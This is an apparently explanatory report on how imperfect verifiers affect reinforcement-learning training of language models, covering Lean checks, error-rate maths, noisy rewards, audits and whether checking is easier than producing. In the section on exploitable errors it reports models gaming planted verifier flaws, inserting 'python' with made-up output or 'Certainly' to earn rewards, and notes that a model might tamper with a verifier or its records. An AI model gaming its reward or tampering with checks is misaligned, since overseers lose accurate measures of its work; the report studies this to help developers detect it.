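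One comparison casts doubt on how much small differences in score mean. A variant of the method rewarded the majority answer even when Lean failed to confirm it. As described, this gives the same reward as training on the majority answer alone, because the Lean check no longer affects the reward. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.16 with the variant and 41.42 when trained on the majority answer alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reinforcement of unproved answers, but both versions reinforce them equally. Unless the two setups differed in some other way, training runs can vary by several points, and the near-ties in the table are less precise than they look.

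Of the answers the Lean check accepted, 84.5% were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct ones. A language model acting as judge had lower precision, at 75.9%, but accepted 96.1% of correct answers. A Lean check is a reasonable substitute where no answer key exists, but it accepts wrong answers far more often than a rule-based checker with a good key. Chen and colleagues trace the Lean check's errors to translation and the other steps before the proof reaches the kernel.

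### What the library doesn't cover

A Lean statement can use only concepts that somebody has defined in Lean. Another system handled geometry instead of AlphaProof because Mathlib lacked what Olympiad geometry needed. The first version of ProofNet spelled out the definition of a "perfect set", a term from analysis, because Mathlib didn't have one. A later version uses the definition Mathlib has since added. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove them equivalent before a theorem about one applies to the other.

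Research papers often rely on newer concepts that Mathlib doesn't have. Formalizing such a paper means writing the definitions as well as the theorem, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning while the file still passes every check. This is slow work even with help from AI. In one project, a mathematician guided an AI system for ten days to formalize a single result in mathematical physics. Lean and Mathlib also change so quickly that a benchmark can stop working within months, and a hurried repair may alter what its statements mean.

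These gaps affect which problems a developer can use for training. Problems in school algebra and number theory are easy to state in Lean, so a translator can supply millions of them. A problem that needs a page of new definitions takes much more work to prepare, although the kernel checks its proof in the same way.

### The 722 manuscripts

A prover could fill a library with correct but trivial theorems such as 17 + 25 = 42 and 17 + 26 = 43. The kernel would accept them all, and its output would not distinguish them from a result that mathematicians had sought for decades. A model that sets its own problems can aim for a suitable level of difficulty, but a difficult theorem isn't necessarily important. So far, it has mostly been people who decide what is worth proving, by choosing the problems.

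OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows this division of labour on a large scale. The company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average may not include the problems that led nowhere. But even if all 4,000 took three hours each, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family, which would still be very little for a research result.

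The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a resolution of an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians have not confirmed these results and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them.

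About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If the developers guarded against loopholes like the `apply?` bug, a reader of those results can concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the claim, instead of checking each step. For the rest, someone still has to read the proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. In a formal proof, the kernel would reject a step that a sign error made invalid.

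Even a faithful formalization doesn't show that a result is new. A model may have rediscovered a theorem from an old paper, and checking this requires a literature search. Mathematicians also want to know whether a proof contains an idea they can use elsewhere, which is harder to judge from thousands of lines of Lean than from a well-written paper. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases, and plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

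Lean can't verify how a proof came about, either. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

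## What a verifier's mistakes do to training

Of the verifiers described so far, only the rules of a game and Lean's kernel come close to perfect. The others all accept some wrong attempts or reject some correct ones. The harm to training depends less on how many mistakes a verifier makes than on which attempts it misjudges.

### How many accepted attempts are correct

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. If a generator makes 1,000 attempts and half are correct, the verifier accepts 475 of the 500 correct attempts and 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted attempts are correct. On a harder task where only 2% of the attempts are correct, the same verifier accepts 19 of the 20 correct attempts and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only 28% of the accepted attempts are correct.

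The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$\text{share of accepted attempts that are correct}=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

Here $p$ is the pass rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts.

On hard tasks, the share of accepted examples that are correct depends almost entirely on the verifier's false positive rate (FPR). With a pass rate of 2% and an FPR of 5%, raising the true positive rate from 95% to 100% would raise that share only from 28% to 29%. To raise it to 95%, the developer would have to cut the FPR to about 0.1%. A verifier that works well on tasks the model solves half the time may therefore be useless on tasks it rarely solves.

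### The ceiling on resampling

A developer can also use a verifier without training the model, by sampling attempts until one passes and returning it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out that false positives limit the accuracy of this method. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but they don't change the chance that whatever passes is correct. On the harder task above, that chance is 28% whether the developer allows a hundred attempts or a million. If the verifier never accepted a wrong attempt, this limit would not exist, and false negatives would only mean sampling for longer.

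Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan tested this on HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and EvalPlus's much larger test sets to check which passing programs were correct. Passing programs were more likely to be wrong when they came from weaker models. The formula predicts some of this, because a lower pass rate lowers the share of correct programs even if the verifier's error rates are the same for both models. For some of the weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could have made them as accurate. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

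They then added a penalty for returning a wrong program. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points, and returning nothing scored zero. Even when computing was free, the best limit on the number of attempts was often five or fewer, and with a high enough penalty it was sometimes best not to use the model. Easy problems tend to get a passing program within the first few attempts. The remaining problems have low pass rates, so a larger share of their passes are false.

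Stroebl and colleagues warn that the ceiling also limits the quality of training data collected by rejection sampling. But the ceiling assumes a fixed generator, and researchers have since studied what happens when the generator trains on that data.

### Random errors

Suppose the generator with a 2% pass rate trains on its accepted attempts and learns to imitate them exactly. Its pass rate rises to 28%. Repeating the process with the same verifier raises it to 88%, then 99%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by TPR/FPR, which is 19 for this verifier. As long as its error rates stay the same, any verifier that accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones would eventually bring the pass rate close to 100%. One that accepts wrong attempts more often would push it towards zero.

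Rad and colleagues derive a similar result for GRPO. The deciding quantity is Youden's index, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. In terms of the pass rate, their equation is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)},\qquad q=p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. A correct attempt earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so $J$ is how much more a correct attempt earns on average. Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines which way the pass rate moves. If $J$ is positive, the pass rate climbs towards 100%. If $J$ is zero, the pass rate has no tendency to move, and if $J$ is negative, the model unlearns the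 task.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome, and that more compute can make up for them. How much more depends on the pass rate as well as on $J$. The delay is longest on tasks with low pass rates, which are already the slowest to learn. For the verifier in the example, $J$ is 0.9 and, according to the equation, the model learns at 90% of normal speed when its pass rate is 50%, at half speed when it is 2%, and at about 13% of normal speed when it is 0.1%.

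The equation describes a single task, assumes small updates, averages over the randomness of sampling, and requires a starting pass rate above zero. It also leaves out GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, the pass rate settles between 0% and 100%, above the reference model's pass rate if $J$ is positive and below it if $J$ is negative. The equation's most important assumption is that the verifier accepts each wrong attempt independently with the same probability.

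To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

| $J$ | Wrong attempts accepted | Correct attempts rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
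| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and almost completely lost the ability when it was only slightly negative. But the runs were too short to show that a noisy verifier eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect one. At $J=0.3$, the model had gained at most 40% as much as it did with a perfect verifier.

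At the same $J$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts the opposite, that progress is faster when there are no false negatives. The main equation fits the result better. At a pass rate of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives, because the rewards vary less and GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

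### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can adjust for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two methods. The "backward" correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

With the verifier from the example, an accepted attempt gets a reward of about 1.056 and a rejected one gets about −0.056. The reward for any one attempt may still be wrong, but the average reward is exactly 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones.

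The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate, which is 5% in the example. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted attempt by 0.05 and that of each rejected attempt by −0.95. The multiplier averages zero for correct attempts and −0.9 for wrong ones, so the average update comes entirely from making wrong attempts less likely. This update has the same direction as the average update from a perfect verifier.

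The second method suits rule-based answer checkers, which produce few false positives. A small language model rechecks a sample of rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate. Using that estimate in the forward correction raised four models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points, compared with using the uncorrected checker.

The backward correction divides by $J$, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct attempts minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so it becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero. If a verifier accepts 55% of correct attempts and 45% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 5.5 for an accepted attempt and −4.5 for a rejected one, and a few chance errors can dominate an update. Overestimating the verifier's error rates also makes the correction less stable, because it makes the estimate of $J$ too small.

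GRPO's normalisation can also cancel a correction. The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which restores the original advantages. The same happens to the forward correction if a developer puts its multipliers through this step. The *Noisy Rewards* paper therefore bypasses the normalisation. The cancellation suggests that when errors are random, ordinary GRPO already updates the model in roughly the right direction, and a correction mostly changes the size of the update.

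When a verifier's errors depend on the content of an attempt, the correction formulas can't remove all the bias with any single pair of error rates. The corrections still helped in one test where the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while corrected training raised it to between 31% and 32%. $J$ was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), so its sign did not predict the drop.

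### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Real verifiers' errors are rarely random. An answer checker that can't parse some notation rejects it every time, and a test suite that misses a bug passes it every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies such systematic errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier.

The task was to add and subtract decimals, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four attempts at each. With the perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

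| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common typesetting command | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any attempt containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any attempt containing "python" | Collapse to near zero |

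Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the models found ways around them. The verifier that rejected English at first rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language-detection software. After that, correct answers were rewarded and accuracy improved. But a model can't always find a way around a verifier's mistakes. If a verifier rejected every answer on some topic, the model would learn nothing about it.

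False positives were more damaging. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong attempt by about step 50. All the attempts in a group then received the same reward, so there was nothing left to learn from. The models trained with "Certainly" mostly put the word at the start of their usual working, and their accuracy plateaued below the level reached with a perfect verifier. The models trained with "python" changed how they worked, writing something that looked like Python code and making up its output, which in the example was −33.054.

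This collapse does not fit the equation for $J$. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 100% and $J$ could not fall below zero. According to the equation, learning could stall but not reverse.

The equation treats "correct" and "wrong" as options a model can simply choose between, but a model can easily change only its way of working. Suppose 10% of attempts use made-up Python and are all wrong, yet the verifier always rewards them. The other 90% work step by step and earn the reward only when they are right, which is 20% of the time. $J$ is then about 0.88, which looks excellent. But made-up Python earns the reward far more often, and writing "python" is much easier to learn than better arithmetic, so the model does it more and its true accuracy falls.

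Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to real success by its "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the attempts containing the trigger. If only one attempt in a group of four is correct, it has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A trigger that appears only in one of the wrong attempts then has a conditional advantage of −0.58, and one that appears in the correct attempt and one wrong attempt has +0.58.

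To test this measure, they trained OLMo with various three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and tended to produce a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded out before they could do harm, but rare ones with a positive advantage could spread along with correct working and still end in a plateau.

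The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the result. One comparison used verifiers that accepted answers within a fixed distance of the right one, either on both sides or on one side only. In the example above, a two-sided verifier with a 10% margin would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, while a one-sided verifier might accept only 79.6 to 87.6. The one-sided verifier always accepts fewer wrong answers from the untrained model, so a developer comparing the two before training would have chosen it, yet it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

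Conditional advantage explains such results better, but calculating it requires a perfect verifier and knowledge of the trigger. A developer with both could usually fix the verifier instead.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier can help. When it was used on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were mostly just delayed. The runs that had collapsed still did so at that frequency, slightly more slowly, and needed the perfect verifier on every other step to avoid it. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so all the useful feedback came from the perfect one.

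These experiments used planted errors, a simple task and fairly small models. Zhang's leaky test suites also passed the same bugs every time, but the model he trained showed no sign of learning to exploit them in 400 steps. A model probably learns to exploit a systematic false positive only if it rewards something the model can easily learn to do more often.

### How much error can training tolerate?

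In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are fairly optimistic about how a verifier's mistakes affect training. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming problems, with a reward based on the share of unit tests that each program passed. For a randomly chosen fraction of groups, they counted every passed test as a failure and every failed test as a pass.

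On 90 other problems, the model scored 89.0% after clean training. Its average score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, was 2.0 points lower with 30% inverted, and fell substantially with 40% inverted.

The uncertainty is larger than these differences. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and for 5% noise from a loss of 4.3 to a gain of 2.7. These intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of the 90 problems. According to the current version of the paper, its results do not establish a general threshold for tolerable noise, so its title goes further than its findings.

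The model could still learn because the errors shrank the average advantage without reversing it. Inverting a group's results reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times its normal value, or 60% of it when $\varepsilon$ is 20%. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so accurate results on other visits were likely to outweigh a misleading one.

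*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong reference answers. They used answers generated by the same model and removed any that turned out to be right.

Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. When the reference answers were random numbers, it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model.

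Sampling error probably doesn't explain the largest gaps. For two models answering the same 500 questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is at most about six points. A ten-point gap on two years of the AIME is only about six questions out of 60. The margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which could matter more for the smaller gaps.

The two papers are easier to reconcile when compared at similar error rates. Zhu and Kang found a loss of only 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong, which would fall well within the intervals Plesner and colleagues report for 5% and 20% noise. The large losses came from a dataset with no correct answers.

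Verifier errors can also be systematic. If a reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one every time the model returns to the question. $J$ is then negative for that question, even if it is well above zero across the whole dataset. Zhu and Kang argue that we can learn little about ordinary RLVR from experiments that flip verdicts at random, because a rule-based verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

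They also tested several proposed remedies, including the forward correction, with half of the reference answers wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than three points below clean training on MATH-500. The forward correction assumes an average error rate, but here the verifier was reliable on half the questions and always wrong on the other half.

Human annotation errors in a real dataset caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang corrected the errors in their sample of database-query tasks, then trained five models on each version. Accuracy was 5 to 12% lower with the original annotations.

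Plesner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the unit tests with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model finished at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores for the model's programs kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge's predictions of a pass were less reliable. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in both how often they were wrong and the kind of mistakes they made.

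The kind of error therefore seems to explain much of the conflict, though the papers also used different tasks, models and amounts of noise. The best evidence comes from Egashira and colleagues, who kept the task and models the same and changed only the errors. In their experiments, false negatives did little lasting harm, even when the same mistake recurred every time. The lasting damage came from false positives that the models could learn to produce.

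Much of this evidence also comes from one family of models. Rad and colleagues used only Qwen, as did Zhu and Kang in their mathematics experiments. Qwen was also the main model for Plesner and colleagues and in nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Since some Qwen models improve in mathematics even with random rewards, their tolerance for a verifier's errors may not carry over to other families. However, Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance in GLM4 9B, from a different developer, and Egashira and colleagues saw the same broad patterns in OLMo.

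### What training records can't reveal

During training, a developer sees which attempts the verifier accepts but not which are correct. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 20% to 80%. The verifier may be perfect, with 80% of attempts now correct. But the reward curve would look identical if still only 20% of attempts were correct and the verifier now accepted all of those and 75% of the wrong ones.

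Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the acceptance rate, $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$, gives only one equation with three unknowns. Moya, Thornley and Lin (September 2026) conclude more generally that observations from training alone usually can't reveal the errors a verifier accepts. The developer needs some outside information about which attempts are correct.

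A developer can directly estimate the share of accepted attempts that are correct by auditing a random sample of them with a slower, more reliable method, such as an expert's review or a much larger set of tests. Checking only rejected attempts, as the *Noisy Rewards* paper does to estimate false negatives, would not detect false positives.

Audits can be fairly cheap because their cost depends on the precision required, not on the number of training attempts. Zhu and Kang reviewed 100 decisions by the language model that helped clean their data and found no mistakes, which implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most about 3%. If an expert charged $100 per check, such an audit would cost $10,000 whether the model had made a thousand attempts or five million. An expert who is far too expensive to score every attempt can therefore still be used for audits.

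Greater precision costs much more. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of accepted attempts are wrong would take about 3,000 checks that find no errors, or $300,000 at $100 per check. Small samples can also miss a new exploit. If 1% of accepted attempts use it, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. By the time the exploit is common enough to find easily, the model may already depend on it.

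An audit also goes out of date as the generator changes. In the experiment with near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% in about 50 steps, so a clean result before training would soon have meant very little. The developer has to repeat the audit during training and look most closely at kinds of attempts that have suddenly become more common. The auditor also has to catch mistakes that the verifier misses, and a second judge model that misses the same mistakes would approve the same wrong attempts. If a model can tamper with the verifier or its records, the developer also needs to keep the audit out of the model's reach.

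## Whether checking is easier than producing

A judge that misses the same mistakes as the verifier is poor at auditing it, and the judge most similar to a generator is the generator itself. But if a model could check its own attempts, its developer would not need answer keys, test suites or experts. Researchers who hope for this usually argue that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

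"Easier" can mean that checking takes less time or less skill, or that the checker has information the generator lacks. Multiplying two proposed factors takes far less time than finding them. A diner who can't cook can still tell that the soup is too salty. A few lines of code can grade a competition problem, but only because somebody solved it beforehand and stored the answer. Answer keys and test runs help mainly by supplying information. A model that rereads its own attempt without tools has the same skill and information as when it wrote it, so its judgment can help only if checking is itself the easier task.

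### The intuition from complexity theory

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing problems require, makes this idea precise. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check within such a bound. For example, deciding whether a Sudoku grid of any size has a solution is an NP problem, because a completed grid is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems lie outside P, which would make their answers much easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

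*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a blog post that collects examples, notes that a solver can sometimes supply a certificate that its solution is the best possible. Suppose the task is to make $x+y$ as large as possible while $x+2y\le4$ and $2x+y\le5$. A solver returns $x=2$ and $y=1$, for a total of 3. Adding the two constraints gives $3x+3y\le9$, so $x+y$ cannot exceed 3. Confirming this takes only simple arithmetic, without a search for alternatives. For a much larger problem, the search might need a powerful computer while the check runs on a phone.

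The theory has little bearing on most of the work people do. It describes how the time needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input, not how long any particular task takes. It requires an exact rule for what counts as a solution, which an essay doesn't have. It also guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. A single input that breaks a program proves it has a security hole, but there is usually no comparably short proof that it has none. The theory also assumes that the checker follows its procedure without error, but a language model may not.

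### Programs that halt

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't easier than producing in general. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Anyone can write one, since a program that prints "hello" will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Multiplication gives a less extreme case. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but there is no known fast way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two.

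Critics reply that Wentworth compares writing one program with judging every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that halts can reject one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, and ask for a clearer one. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need instruments that can measure 6.0000001 inches. Some critics add that in complexity theory, verifying means checking a solution together with its proof, so whoever multiplied the two primes should supply them along with the product.

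Wentworth answers that sending work back is a weak defence against a producer who wants bad work accepted. Such a producer looks for cases that fool the checker, so the check has to work on every possible input. One critic responds that security holes are hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, so one AI system could look for flaws in another's work and a person could confirm them. But confirming flaws one by one doesn't show that none remain. Wentworth also notes that people rarely notice when a flaw has fooled them, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

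The critics are right that developers can design tasks to be easier to check. Many websites accept text in a simple formatting language but not raw HTML, because it is difficult to confirm that arbitrary HTML is harmless. Developers restrict a model's output for the same reason when they make it put its answer in a box. Rejecting anything unclear produces false negatives, but these mostly just delay training. Wentworth's argument still holds when a checker accepts bad work without realising that it is unclear, because reinforcement learning makes every accepted attempt more likely, even if the generator has no intent to deceive. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the models that learned to write "python" had found a flaw in the verifier this way.

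### The gap as a measurement

Song and colleagues made the question measurable for a particular generator and verifier. Let $A(f)$ be the share of generator $f$'s attempts that are correct. The verifier $g$ gives each attempt a score $\hat u_g$, and a weight $w$ turns the score into a decision, for example 1 to keep the attempt and 0 to discard it. The generator-verifier gap is then

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=A\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-A(f),$$

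where $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the attempts that remain after filtering. If a model checks its own work, $f$ and $g$ are the same. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the most that accuracy could have risen there, then averages over the questions.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one question. Forty are correct, 30 contain an arithmetic slip, and 30 rest on a misconception. When the model checks its work, it rejects every attempt with a slip but accepts those with the misconception, because the same misconception affects its checking. It therefore keeps 70 attempts, of which 40 are correct. Accuracy rises from 40% to 57.1%, a gap of 17.1 points. The largest possible gain was 60 points, so the relative gap is 17.1/60, or about 29%.

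If the model then trains on those 70 attempts and learns to imitate them exactly, it stops making slips, so 57% of its new attempts are correct and 43% come from the misconception. It accepts all of them, so the gap is zero. The model's judgment hasn't changed, but Youden's index has fallen from 0.5 to 0 because the only mistakes left are ones it can't recognise. Filtering with an answer key would have produced a gap of 60 points before training and would still produce one of 43 points afterwards.

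### What earlier models could check

Song and colleagues measured this gap in models from 2023 and 2024 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models judged their own attempts in three ways: by the probability they gave to the word "Correct", by writing out reasoning and then a score, and by comparing attempts in pairs in a knockout tournament. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models. Attempts were judged by written scores for school mathematics, by the probability of "Correct" for trivia, and by written reasoning for Sudoku. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

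| Parameters | Mathematics: accuracy | Gap | Relative gap | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 81.7 | 2.1 | 14.3 | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues found that in mathematics, the relative gap rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used in pre-training, although the absolute gap didn't grow steadily with model size. Larger models made fewer mistakes and caught a larger share of them. But in the older Qwen-1.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter one when both gave written scores.

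The conclusion that small models can't improve themselves also has exceptions. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3 to 5 points in mathematics with most settings of the "Correct" method, but lost almost 7 with a stricter cutoff. Nobody could have relied on that gain, because finding out which cutoff worked required the true answers. Written scores also did little to distinguish between answers, since every model most often gave its own work 10 out of 10.

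Trivia showed almost no gap at any model size. Checking an answer about who won an election requires the same fact as producing it, so a model that could check the answer would probably have got it right in the first place. The failure on sudoku is more surprising, because sudoku solutions are usually considered easy to check. The puzzles were only four squares by four, so a checker had to confirm that each of twelve rows, columns and boxes contained the numbers 1 to 4. Yet among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest was skilled enough at this quick check to benefit from it, and filtering roughly tripled its accuracy.

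When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator, because larger generators' remaining errors were harder to spot. When a model trained repeatedly on its own filtered answers, the gap disappeared after two or three rounds with written judgments, but after only one with the "Correct" method. The model's answers also became less varied. This still happened when a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion one, but not when the researchers filtered with the true answers. This fits the example above, in which errors that the verifier accepts make up more and more of the training data.

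### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a large gap between recognising facts and producing them, in apparent conflict with the trivia result. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, though the gap usually closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

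Davidson and colleagues showed a model the right answer or a plausible wrong one, whereas Song and colleagues filtered only a model's own attempts. A checker can't select a right answer that the model never produces. If right answers are rare, most of the attempts an imperfect checker accepts may still be wrong.

When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models to change a fact, the models stopped producing the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A model in this state would be a poor filter for text containing outdated facts.

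GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models were also tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For poorly covered events, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with the most coverage they could do both. The gap between recognising and producing facts is therefore partly a stage in learning, and it can disappear as a model learns more.

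### Training on the majority vote

A developer can also treat the most common final answer among a model's attempts as correct and reward the attempts that agree with it. This adds almost no compute beyond sampling, since methods like GRPO already use many attempts per question.

Voting works when correct attempts agree with one another more than wrong ones do. This is often true in mathematics, because there are many ways to go wrong and they lead to different numbers. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of attempts can win if the other 70% are scattered. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors due to chance from errors that occur because the model is usually wrong, using a simplified case with only two possible answers. If each attempt is correct with probability 60%, a vote of 15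 attempts picks the right answer 79% of the time and a vote of 101 does so about 98% of the time. If the probability is 40%, the same votes are right only 21% and 2% of the time. More attempts reduce the errors due to chance, but they make a wrong majority look more certain. Without outside information, a developer generally can't tell which of the two cases applies.

Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly right even when the majority answers are mostly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the true answer is 12, and eight attempts give 15, 15, 12 and five other wrong numbers, all different. The vote picks 15, so it wrongly rewards two attempts and wrongly rejects the 12, but it correctly rejects the other five. The 92% figure makes the rewards look better than they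 are because it includes correct rejections like these, even from groups where every rewarded attempt is wrong.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO can make this worse. GRPO gives larger advantages to rarer outcomes, so it reinforces attempts that agree with the majority most strongly when that majority is least trustworthy.

### How wrong votes can still teach

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why the method improves a model even though so many votes are wrong. All the questions in a batch change the same parameters, and in the paper's experiments a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes. Wrong votes that push in random directions largely cancel out, just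 as 256 steps in random directions typically end about 16 steps from the start instead of 256.

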